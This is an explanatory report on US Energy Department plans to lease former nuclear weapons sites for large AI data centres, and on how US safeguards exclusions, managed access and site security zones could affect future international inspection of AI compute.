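# AI data centres on restricted US nuclear sites and the prospects for international inspection

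## What is planned on US nuclear land, and why might anyone need to inspect it?

The United States Department of Energy owns the sites where the country made the uranium, plutonium and tritium for its nuclear weapons. Some have shut, and contractors will be cleaning them up for decades. Others still serve the weapons programme. Since 2025 the department has been offering parts of this land to private companies that want to build data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). The plans are for very large amounts of AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large AI models, and the data centres that house them.

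Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips running together for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to users takes more. The chips draw so much electricity that the industry usually describes a data centre by its power demand rather than its floor space. One gigawatt supplies about 750,000 homes, according to a utilities' rule of thumb cited in an Associated Press report carried by WTOP.

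The location matters because several governments now want international rules for the most powerful AI systems and a way to check compliance, which might mean inspecting the computers in person. US law closes parts of the nuclear sites to outsiders, and the United States excludes activities of direct national security significance from the agreement under which international inspectors visit its nuclear facilities. These rules were not written with AI in mind, and nobody has yet had to decide how they would apply to a building full of privately owned chips.

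### The leasing programme

In April 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy named 16 of its sites as places where a data centre could be built quickly, and in July it cut the list to four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Announcing the choice, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called it "a bold step to accelerate the next Manhattan Project". The department then issued invitations to developers for Savannah River in September, Oak Ridge in October and Paducah in November.

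The biggest project came from outside the shortlist. In March 2026 the department announced a data centre campus at Portsmouth, a shut uranium enrichment plant near Piketon in southern Ohio. The developer is SB Energy, which the Japanese investor SoftBank controls, and the tenant will be OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. NVIDIA (2026), which will supply the chips, put the first phase at 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, with an option on a further 3.75. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* gives a figure of 10 gigawatts, which presumably includes cooling and other overheads. On either figure it was the largest data centre project announced by August. According to Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio*, the campus spans private and federal land, and its first capacity should come online in 2028. Pike County (2026),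 the local government, expects up to seventeen data centre buildings.

Several parties would therefore have a say over each of those buildings. The department owns part of the land, SB Energy will own and operate the data centre, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. Nvidia has guaranteed some of the value of the finished buildings, up to $105 billion for the first phase. The US government would have to secure entry for an international inspector from at least the operator and the tenant, whatever the status of the land.

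Savannah River was built in the 1950s to make weapons material. It had five reactors and two chemical separations plants, and produced about 36 tonnes of plutonium between 1953 and 1988, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The 310-square-mile site is now used for cleanup, waste management and the disposal of nuclear materials. It also houses a national laboratory and a field office of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile. In July 2026 the NNSA chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre. The data centre would have about 2 gigawatts of generation beside it, gas at first and nuclear later.

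Nine days after that announcement, the department named a developer for Paducah, where a plant enriched uranium until 2013. Brookfield, an investment firm, is to build and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, and the power company NextEra Energy is to add 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and completion in 2031. A Brookfield spokesperson told the Associated Press that about 30% of the money would go to construction and the rest to equipment, including servers and chips. Brookfield had no tenant to announce at that point. Cleanup of the old plant will continue around the campus, since the department does not expect to finish it before 2065.

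The programme has stalled at Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy had invited proposals for two parcels, one of 95 acres near the national laboratory and one of 150 acres that includes part of the former K-25 complex, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium for atomic bombs. Companies responded, and on 4 August 2026 the department was still promoting the reservation as an "American Energy Hub", its label for old weapons land turned over to industry (U.S. Department of Energy, *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State Launches Nation’s Next American Energy*, 2026). Three weeks later, a department spokesman told Pounds that it was turning the proposals down for now but had not ruled out data centres there in future (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). No AI developer has emerged for Idaho. In a separate scheme, the department picked Utah, Oklahoma and Tennessee as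 possible hosts for a new nuclear campus and left Idaho off the list (Erblat and Merzbach, *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*, 2026).

The Ohio lease that OpenAI signed in August is a contract with SB Energy to use the data centre. SB Energy needs a separate lease from the department for the federal part of the land, and at the end of August the department was still working to complete and sign its leases at both Portsmouth and Paducah. No signing has been reported since, though the parties could have signed without publicity. At Savannah River, the NNSA stressed that picking Amentum was not a final lease award and that any lease depends on permits and on safety and security reviews, according to MeriTalk, a trade outlet on government technology.

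| Site | Developer | Planned size | Position in early December 2026 | Latest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 8 GW of computing equipment | Private lease signed; no report of a signed federal land lease | Hindustan Times; Pounds |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Developer chosen; no report of a signed federal land lease | U.S. Department of Energy; Pounds |
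| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease negotiations, last reported in July | MeriTalk |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Proposals turned down for now | Pounds |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None named | None | No developer announced | None found |

Some of these projects may never be built. Kentucky's utility regulator has yet to approve the Paducah power contract. In Ohio, the Pike County commissioners approved a non-binding outline of terms with SB Energy on 18 November, and residents then spent more than three and a half hours questioning it. "Nothing has been decided," the county's lawyer told them (Tackett, 2026, *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*). But the federal government has shown no sign of losing interest. Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh visited Cincinnati in October to promote the Ohio project and its power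 supply (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

The Department of War has also offered 12 of its own sites for data centre leases. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compared these with 17 Energy Department sites and found that nearly every candidate lacks the generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data centre. Each of the three live projects therefore comes with its own power plant. Nobody will need an inspector to learn that these campuses exist, because satellites can pick out multi-gigawatt gas plants and rows of cooling equipment, and the developers publish their capacities in press releases. An outsider would have far more trouble finding out what the chips inside are doing.

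### Where AI agreements stand

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel through which each government could contact the other about an AI incident. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

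The two leaders followed up in November, when they met in Shenzhen around a summit of Pacific economies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had set out modest aims beforehand. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and to set up the direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the line was already working.

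Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This may be a valuable norm, but it is hard to see how a visitor to a data centre could confirm that it was being followed. Trump had also told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports.

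The other initiative, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", proposes more. Twenty-two political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched it during the UN General Assembly in September. They asked companies to publish safety protocols and submit to mandatory testing and outside review, and they asked governments to report serious incidents to one another. They asked the UN only to consider creating a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The Tribune's opinion piece *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* likens this idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. It also reports that the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign. The call therefore lacks the support of the country that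 owns the sites in Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina.

So no treaty now provides for inspecting AI compute, in the United States or elsewhere. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI treaty on the arms control model "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. His forecast looks right for the next year or two. Even the incident channel has secrecy problems. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

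The buildings will outlast the current diplomacy, though. If OpenAI's 20 years run from the first capacity in 2028, they end in 2048, and the builders at Paducah do not expect to finish until 2031. Official positions can change much faster. In September Trump was reluctant to add any guardrails, and eight weeks later he announced joint ones with China. The land leases and building layouts that the department settles now will still be in place if a later government wants an agreement that this one does not.

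### What inspectors check

The usual model for international inspection is the nuclear safeguards system. Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting checks, seals, cameras and inspections, which verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from civil use to weapons. A state first submits a declaration, a formal statement of what it has, where it is and what it is used for. Inspectors then check the declaration on site by counting and measuring what they find, taking samples and reading the instruments they left on the last visit.

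Much of this is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant begins the year with 1,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 400 and ships out 350. Its books should show 1,050 kilograms. If inspectors can find only 1,048, the missing 2 kilograms are "material unaccounted for", and the inspectors have to judge whether ordinary measurement error explains the gap or somebody has taken the uranium.

IAEA safeguards cover nuclear material, so a data centre does not come under them just because it shares federal land with plutonium. An inspector who may weigh uranium at an enrichment plant has no mandate to ask what AI models are being trained on servers next door. The United States also has no obligation to accept IAEA inspections at home, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state, but it does so voluntarily.

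An agreement on AI compute would need its own version of these steps. A government might declare where its large data centres are, how many chips each one has and what kind of work they do, and inspectors might visit to check. Inspectors can detect that uranium has left a plant by measuring what remains, but they could not detect a forbidden training run by counting chips, because the same chips could train a permitted model one month and a forbidden one the next. They would probably also want to learn something about the computing itself, which is the sort of request that makes both companies and security officials nervous.

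NNSA Administrator Brandon Williams has already said that the Savannah River proposal would "strengthen our national security", and Amentum's chief executive made much the same claim. Although such statements do not determine a building's legal status, the United States withholds nuclear activities from inspection when it considers them significant to national security, and a future administration that wanted to keep inspectors away from an AI campus could easily cite them. The risk varies by site. Savannah River, where NNSA work continues, accounts for less than a tenth of the planned capacity, and most of the rest would be at or around a closed enrichment plant in Ohio.

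If governments concluded an agreement requiring declarations and on-site checks of AI compute, and the United States joined it, inspectors would want to see the Piketon campus for the same reason as any other campus of its size. Operators of ordinary commercial data centres would not welcome inspectors either, since they have trade secrets, customers' data and models to protect. The question is whether a data centre on the Energy Department's land would be harder to open to inspectors than the same building in an industrial park.

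## What does the US safeguards offer to the IAEA leave out, and who decides?

The United States opened its civil nuclear plants to inspectors mainly to settle a commercial grievance. In 1967, during negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that the draft required safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. They expected inspectors to interrupt work at their plants and learn industrial secrets, while American and British competitors carried on undisturbed. By the end of the year the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to the State Department history in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*.

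President Lyndon Johnson answered the objection on 2 December 1967. He promised that, once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all its nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. Johnson's promise became the US voluntary offer, which was signed in 1977, entered into force in 1980 and includes his exception as the national security exclusion.

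The offer was a demonstration, so its value never depended on finding US violations. It places no limit on what the country does with its nuclear material. The government may move plutonium from an inspected store to a place that inspectors cannot enter, and the agreement does not prevent its use in a warhead. The IAEA words its annual findings to allow for such withdrawals. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded that material under safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use that year or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements".

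### From the list to the inspection

The United States decides which facilities go on its eligible facilities list, and the IAEA chooses from that list. When a company applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to build a civil nuclear plant, the NRC nominates the plant for the list. Other federal agencies then check whether the plant has a connection to national security work. If they find none, the State Department sends the updated list to Congress and then, if Congress does not object, to the IAEA. The Energy Department nominates its own facilities, which the NRC does not license.

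The IAEA can select a listed facility for full inspection or, under a separate protocol, only for regular reports on its nuclear material. The United States then has 45 days to supply design information, according to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*. The operator fills in a questionnaire about the plant's layout and material flow, leaving out anything classified. The IAEA then proposes where to measure, what to seal and where to put its equipment, and negotiates the details with the government and the operator. It gives notice of each visit and names its inspectors, and NRC staff accompany them at licensed plants.

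The IAEA selects few of the facilities that the US offers for inspection. The US list has close to 300, up from about 265 in the NRC's *International Safeguards* (2008). According to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, last reviewed in December 2020, only one was under inspection, the K-Area Material Storage vault at Savannah River. Four others, three fuel fabrication plants and an enrichment plant, submitted accounting reports but were not inspected. The IAEA had selected only about 20 US facilities for inspection since 1980.

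Most of the 300 are uninspected mainly because the IAEA has better uses for its money and inspectors, not because of American secrecy. In 1970 and 1971, a committee working out the new safeguards agreements realised that there would be as many eligible plants in the United States and Britain as in all the non-nuclear states combined. Inspecting every one would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia proposed that the agency fully inspect only plants that were of advanced design or competed with foreign ones, and the IAEA agreed.

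The K-Area vault is also on the site where Amentum is negotiating to build a data centre and where the NNSA still works. The United States has therefore decided IAEA access at Savannah River facility by facility, rather than closing the whole site.

Under Article 34 of the voluntary offer, the United States may also add facilities to its list or remove them at any time. If the IAEA has already selected the facility, the government must give notice and state how much nuclear material is inside, but "in exceptional circumstances" it may skip the advance notice. A centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, now the site of the OpenAI project, went on the list in July 1983 and came off it two years later, after the Energy Department had cancelled the centrifuge programme and removed the material. Taking the plant off the list was routine, but the same article would let officials remove one that was running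 normally.

### Why the word "locations" matters

After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA's members wrote a model protocol that gave inspectors more information and access to more places. Non-nuclear states again pressed the United States to accept the burden it was urging on them. It signed an Additional Protocol in 1998, with a wider exclusion than the one in the voluntary offer. The protocol entered into force in 2009, according to Hanks's *IAEA Safeguards at United States Commercial Nuclear Facilities and Locations*. The exclusion that Britain signed in June 2018, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2018), differs from both American ones.

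| Agreement | What the state may keep out | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary offer, 1977 | Facilities | The facility is associated with activities of direct national security significance |
| US Additional Protocol, 1998 | Any declaration or visit under the protocol | The United States decides that it would give the IAEA access to such activities, or to locations or information associated with them |
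| UK agreement, 2018 | Facilities, parts of facilities, or nuclear material | National security reasons |

The two American clauses could lead to different decisions about the same building. Suppose a company makes fuel for civil reactors in a workshop on rented land inside a weapons site, and the only road to it passes a building where the NNSA handles tritium. To exclude the workshop under the 1977 wording, officials would have to find that the workshop itself was associated with weapons work. The company could reply that it doesn't sell anything to the NNSA or buy anything from it.

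That reply would not help under the protocol. Officials need only decide that a visit would give inspectors access to a location associated with weapons work, and the tritium building is plainly such a location. They might also decide that the whole fenced area, including the workshop, is such a location. The decision depends on what a visitor could reach or learn on the way, whatever the workshop itself does. If an AI agreement used the same wording, a data centre on that plot could fall under the exclusion even if its chips ran nothing more sensitive than a consumer chatbot.

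Britain can exclude facilities for "national security reasons", a broader ground than the US one, which requires an association with activities of "direct" national security significance. But Britain can exclude just part of a facility and leave the rest on its list, which is useful for a building with one sensitive room. It must also give advance notice of every deletion, even in unusual circumstances.

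### Who invokes the exclusion, and who can object

Colin Powell's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) contains the article-by-article analysis that he submitted to the president with the protocol that year as Secretary of State. Under that analysis, the United States has "sole discretion" to decide whether an activity qualifies. In practice, the department or agency whose secrets are at stake decides, subject to the president's authority and to principles the executive branch adopted in 1998. On Energy Department land, that would usually be the Energy Department.

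The IAEA has some formal means of objecting. Under the voluntary offer, either side can demand consultations or take a dispute about the agreement's meaning to three arbitrators, whose ruling binds both. Only the United States has a right to put such a question to the IAEA's Board of Governors. But the arbitrators must work from the text, which lets the United States change its list "as it deems appropriate" and apply the protocol's exclusion wherever it "decides" that inspectors would otherwise get the access the exclusion is meant to prevent. Unless the agency could prove bad faith, it is hard to see what it could argue. Powell also told the president that the IAEA "knows and accepts" that the United States will keep some nuclear material and activities undeclared, including some at places in its civil programme.

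The exclusion affects declarations as well as visits. The United States planned to declare only unclassified activities that it could let the IAEA see well enough to check. An excluded building is therefore left out of the declaration entirely, so inspectors cannot learn from the declaration that there is a building to ask about. The IAEA can still request access to an undeclared place to take environmental samples, but the United States can refuse.

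Short of exclusion, the government can use managed access, letting inspectors in under agreed limits. Every country with an additional protocol may do this to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that would help someone build a bomb. Only the United States negotiated a further right to use it for activities of direct national security significance. Powell's analysis gives an example close to the situation on the leased sites. An installation does both unclassified civil nuclear work and national security work, and officials find that they can show inspectors the civil work while hiding the national security work.

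A side agreement lists the methods of managed access. Hosts may clear papers from offices, cover sensitive equipment "such as computers", log off computer systems, switch off data displays, or in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors. These precautions interfere little with weighing uranium, because inspectors do not need to examine the computers to do it. At a data centre, inspectors would come to examine the computers, and they would learn little beyond the size of the hall if the racks were covered and the screens blank. Negotiators could apply the principle of managed access to AI, but they would have to write a new list of methods.

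Powell's analysis also gave one example of how the government would apply the exclusion to whole sites. The government would use it to stop the IAEA from taking environmental samples at "current or former nuclear weapon production complex sites". Dust in an old enrichment plant can still carry traces of what the plant made, so samples could reveal secrets even after the plant has closed. The same concern could apply at Portsmouth and Paducah, but only to swabs and soil samples, which an AI inspector would not need.

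### What the departments do with it

The clearest evidence of an administrative habit is the 2019 instruction *Application of the National Security Exclusion*, which tells military officials at the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) how to apply the clause. They review every proposed update to the eligible facilities list and every proposed declaration, including those from the Energy Department, and have 60 days to name the entries they want removed. They must remove a facility if its "proximity to or association with" a defence site could give the IAEA access to that site. The instruction also applies the proximity test to the 1977 agreement, although that agreement's text covers only association.

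Reviewers also exclude a facility if they lack the information to judge it, until they have that information. The Department of Defense's *Application of the National Security Exclusion* (2008), an earlier version of the instruction, had a similar rule for disputes during a visit. If American officials disagreed about whether to let an inspector proceed, and the treaty's deadlines left no time to settle it, the military members of the host team had to apply the exclusion first and argue afterwards. That version also defined activities of direct national security significance broadly, as any current or former defence activity connected with military capability, including supply and infrastructure support.

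The instruction requires officials to try managed access first, but to refuse access when in doubt. It protects only military interests, so it would not by itself keep inspectors out of a data centre in Ohio that had no defence site nearby. It also does not show how often anyone has used the clause.

The Senate's March 2004 resolution consenting to the protocol attached two conditions and eight understandings, which added further protection without changing the basic discretion. The Department of Defense attributed several of its preparations to that resolution. The department had to finish its security review of the first declaration before the protocol took effect, and have its managed access procedures ready within 180 days afterwards. Such preparations delay the start of inspections but make them easier to carry out, because the host has already decided what to hide.

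The protocol allows the United States to exclude locations but does not require it to. The 2006 implementing act uses firmer language. In its opening findings, codified at *22 USC 8101*, Congress said that the country "will not allow any inspection activities" at locations of direct national security significance and will declare nothing about them. Findings normally explain a law rather than create duties, but an official who wanted to show the IAEA a borderline site would still have to explain why this finding did not cover it.

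The Energy Department's rules for complying with both agreements are in Order 142.2A, *Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreement and Additional Protocol* (Veal, 2006). The department still lists the order as current, and the NNSA is responsible for it. Both the order and the manual for carrying it out include requirements for contractors. The head of each field office decides which contracts should include the manual's requirements (Department of Energy, *DOE M 142.2-1*, 2008). That arrangement suits the companies that run laboratories and cleanup for the government. But SB Energy and Brookfield would be tenants, so the requirements might never apply to them unless the department wrote equivalent terms into their leases.

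The Department of Energy's current order on access by foreign nationals, *DOE O 142.3C* (2026), also exempts IAEA inspections. The exemption depends on the safeguards agreement, so a foreign AI inspector could not rely on it. But it shows that the department can adapt its security rules to inspections that the United States has agreed to.

### Would an AI agreement copy the clause?

Safeguards cover only nuclear material, so the Department of Energy does not need to exclude a data centre. It could not list one as eligible anyway, because its *List of Facilities Eligible for Safeguards* by definition includes only places containing "source or special fissionable material".

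An IAEA inspector might be able to enter such a building if it shared a site with a nuclear reactor. The developers at Savannah River hope to add nuclear power later. If the United States listed a reactor there and the IAEA selected it, the government would have to give a general description of every building on the reactor's site, and inspectors could ask to visit any of them. But the United States draws the site boundary and could leave the data centre outside it. Even if the data centre were inside, inspectors could look only for undeclared nuclear material, and their hosts could cover the computers.

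The exclusion's wording and the way of handling doubtful cases could both carry over to AI, and there is good reason to expect American negotiators to want both. The agreement of 1977, the protocol of 1998 and the act of 2006 all kept the key terms of Johnson's 1967 phrase, and each cited the previous text as its precedent. The exclusion also made the protocol easier to ratify. When President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate, he said the exclusion and managed access made him confident that the protocol was compatible with national security. An AI treaty would need the same two-thirds majority, and senators would probably want the same reassurance. The preference for exceptions extends beyond nuclear matters, since the United States also attached one of its own when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

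The Pentagon's rule about missing information could affect data centres more than it has affected nuclear plants. A reviewer can usually find out what a fuel factory makes, but to assess a data centre they would have to know what the tenant is computing at the time, which the tenant may not want to disclose. If officials excluded every data centre whose work they could not identify, they might exclude many with nothing secret in them.

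The parallel is doubtful mainly because the voluntary offer had an unusual purpose. Other countries wanted American companies to face the same inconvenience as their own. They did not need inspections to tell them whether the United States was making weapons, because everyone knew that it was and the treaty allowed it to. Powell could therefore assure the president that the protocol "contains no arms control or disarmament undertakings". An agreement to limit dangerous AI training would consist almost entirely of such undertakings. China would have no reason to accept it if the United States could withdraw any data centre from inspection without explanation, and the United States would be unlikely to want China to have that power either. Each side would have to weigh protecting its own secrets against giving the other places to hide dangerous training.

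Commercial pressure might also work against a broad exclusion. Under Article 2 of the voluntary offer, the IAEA must take account of the US duty not to discriminate between US companies in similar positions. If inspectors visited a data centre in a Texas industrial park but could not enter OpenAI's campus at Piketon, the company in Texas would have the same complaint that Japan had in 1967, that it bore the cost of inspection and the risk to its secrets while a competitor avoided both. OpenAI would avoid them only because its data centre was on a restricted nuclear site.

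Whether an AI agreement would include a similar exclusion depends largely on the kind of agreement. If the United States offered a few inspections to persuade smaller countries to accept AI rules, it would be repeating Johnson's gesture, and lawyers could copy the exclusion almost word for word. On-site checks are more likely to be part of a bargain between rivals that each want to know what the other is doing. Such a bargain seems almost certain to include some protection for military secrets, since neither government would sign without it, but neither seems likely to let the other decide alone what to exclude.

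For the leased sites, the wording of an exclusion would matter more than whether one existed. A clause limited to secret activities would leave a commercial data centre open to inspectors, whoever owned the land. If the clause also covered associated locations, American officials could bar inspectors from the same building because of neighbouring facilities. The outcome would depend on how close those facilities were and what inspectors could see or reach on their way in.

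## Which parts of a nuclear site are secret, and where would the data centres stand?

The Energy Department divides its nuclear sites into zones, and the entry rules for each zone depend on what it holds. The outer boundary at Savannah River encloses a plutonium vault, a laboratory and a lot of open land. A data centre could stand inside that boundary, miles from anything secret.

### From the property line to the plutonium

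The Department of Energy sets out the current rules in Order 473.1A, *Physical Protection Program* (2021). The order creates several kinds of security area, each a bounded part of a site with its own entry rules. In a 2002 order that it later cancelled, the department described the layout as concentric, with rules that get stricter towards the centre. The strictest rules protect special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which the department sorts into four categories. Category I covers the quantities and forms most useful for a bomb.

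| Security area | What it is for | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|
| General access area | Places that need little protection | The public, on posted conditions |
| Property protection area | Staff and ordinary government property | People whom the site admits under local rules |
| Limited area | Classified matter, or Category III nuclear material | People with the right clearance, and escorted visitors |
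| Protected area | Category II nuclear material or more | As for a limited area, with tighter controls |
| Material access area | Category I nuclear material | The tightest controls on the site |

The biggest change for a visitor comes at the edge of the limited area. A property protection area may have little more than a gate and a badge check, and the order does not require a clearance for entry. A limited area has physical barriers and equipment to detect intruders. Anyone without the right clearance needs an escort, and each site's security plan sets how many visitors one escort may take. Vehicles may enter only on official business.

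The department bars weapons, explosives and illegal drugs from all its property unless authorised. From the limited area inwards, it also restricts portable devices that can record or transmit, so a visitor needs written approval in advance for a phone, laptop or camera. Even a wireless hearing aid may need a security official's approval. Someone inspecting an AI data centre would presumably want to bring instruments and take readings away, and would have to clear each device beforehand.

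A single building can have several sets of rules, because the department can put vaults and special rooms for intelligence material inside a larger zone. No-trespassing signs are a poor guide to secrecy. The department posts them on land in its custody, much of which holds nothing classified, and trespassers face penalties under federal law.

Foreign visitors also need approval under the department's separate order on access by foreign nationals, which exempts IAEA inspections. Before approving a visit, a site generally considers the visitor's nationality and employer, the subject of the visit and the risk of espionage. Approval is not a clearance, which foreign nationals cannot normally obtain. A foreign AI inspector would therefore need an escort in any limited area, even if a treaty gave them the right to visit.

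### Secrets that move

Some secrets at these sites are not tied to a place. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever wrote it and wherever they were, whereas most government secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them.

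To see Restricted Data, a person normally needs a Q or L clearance from the Department of Energy, but a clearance is not always enough. Some weapons secrets concern use control, the features that stop anyone setting off a warhead without authority. A Department of Energy (2010) order restricted this information to people with a verified need to know it for their jobs. An agreement that gave a few inspectors clearances would not, by itself, entitle them to read whatever they came across.

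These rules affect a data centre differently from a uranium plant, because an ordinary data centre can become a security area when it receives classified data. Suppose a weapons laboratory rents a few hundred chips in a commercial hall and loads a large archive of old, classified test results onto them. The day before, any technician with a company badge could enter the hall. Now it must be protected as at least a limited area, with barriers, cleared staff and a ban on unapproved phones, for as long as the data stays.

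The finished model could cause the same problem. If someone could recover weapons data by questioning a model trained on it, the department would probably treat the model itself as Restricted Data. Every computer holding a copy would then need the same protection, even one in an ordinary industrial park.

### The offered land, site by site

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), its invitation to developers for Oak Ridge, contains the fullest public description of any offered land. The department has for now turned down the proposals it received, but the document is still the best guide to the terms it wants.

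The larger parcel is in the East Tennessee Technology Park, which replaced the K-25 enrichment complex. The department listed "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions" there. Non-federal land surrounds the parcel, and a tenant would share the internal roads with the neighbours. A history museum and a viewing platform next to it receive visitors every day.

Preservation rules would restrict a developer there more than secrecy would. The K-25 building was a mile from end to end, and its footprint is now part of a national historical park. Preservation agreements reserve the footprint for commemorating and explaining the Manhattan Project, although the parties can amend the agreements. The department presumed that any data centre built there would have to show people on the viewing platform how big the original building was.

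The cleanup also left restrictions on how the land can be used. Groundwater under part of it contains volatile chemicals and technetium-99, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. A tenant could not use the groundwater, would need the department's approval to dig, and would have to keep vapours out of the buildings. An inspector might need a safety briefing, but nothing about the land itself is a reason to require a security clearance.

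The second Oak Ridge parcel is closer to sensitive work. Its two pieces lie on either side of a state highway immediately west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The department described it as outside the laboratory's fence and again listed no restrictions on access. But it borders controlled land, including patrol roads, to the west. An inspector could reach the data centre by public road, but an official applying the Pentagon's proximity test could cite the nearby laboratory and controlled land.

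At Savannah River, the NNSA offered ten tracts totalling 3,103 acres, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). That is less than 2% of the site. The NNSA expected to lease about 450 acres and was willing to negotiate over other land, according to summaries of the tender documents in *Request for Proposals* on Sweetspot, a website that tracks government contracts. It is not clear which tract Amentum would get.

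According to the same summaries, people working in the tenant's buildings would not need clearances, but they would have to follow the site's badge and entry rules to get there. This suggests that the data centre would be inside the site's outer controls but outside any limited area. Visitors would need approval from the NNSA's badge office before they could reach the company's buildings, whereas at the East Tennessee Technology Park the public can already come within sight of the plot.

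Much less is public about Paducah. The Department of Energy offered up to 700 acres for a three-phase development combining AI data centres with advanced nuclear power. Contamination controls from the cleanup probably apply to parts of the land, but the published summaries do not show where the campus would be relative to the old enrichment plant's fences. Equipment left in a closed plant may still be classified, because Restricted Data includes methods of producing enriched uranium.

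Portsmouth has the same uncertainty, and ownership complicates it further because the Energy Department's security areas would not normally extend to the private part of the campus. The terms offered to bidders at the four shortlisted sites may not apply to Portsmouth. Without the federal lease and a site plan, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether any of the buildings would be behind a government fence.

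The location of a data centre is hardest to predict at the Idaho site. The department identified about 44,000 acres there, ten times the area of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its Idaho office invited applications on 9 September 2025 (NNSA, 2025), but no developer or exact plot has been announced since. Access rules could vary a good deal between plots in an area that large.

### What a tenant would have to accept

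A parcel outside the security areas still comes with security conditions. At Oak Ridge, construction would have to meet the department's security requirements, and a tenant could not do anything that harmed the site's security. The department could also require the tenant to put up a department-approved perimeter fence. Commercial data centres usually have fences, so a fence around one at Oak Ridge would not show that anything inside was classified.

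The Department of Energy reserved the right for its employees and agents to enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. No company could sublet without the department's written approval. The department would therefore have a say over who owned the building and, at least if the user needed a sublease, who used the computers.

At Oak Ridge, a bidder had to be a US company with majority American ownership and control, and the department would not consider offers from foreign organisations. According to Sweetspot, bidders at Savannah River also had to be majority American-owned and pass a review for foreign influence. SB Energy, which is controlled by the Japanese company SoftBank, would appear to fail the Oak Ridge rule if the department had applied it at Portsmouth. The department may have used different terms there, or SB Energy may have satisfied the rule in some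 other way, so the ownership requirement seems more flexible than its wording suggests.

At Oak Ridge the review would continue throughout the lease. The tenant would have to report changes in its foreign connections within 15 business days. If the department found a serious risk that it could not reduce, it could end the lease, and the tenant could not appeal the finding.

One of the possible lease terms could directly affect inspections. It would require the tenant to give advance notice if any entity from a "foreign country of concern" was going to have physical or remote access to the project's equipment after delivery. The clause is presumably meant for suppliers and maintenance firms, but read literally, it could also cover a Chinese government inspector examining a server. The department could then demand precautions or even terminate the lease. It could also waive the clause for a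 treaty inspection, but someone would have to notice the conflict before the inspector arrived.

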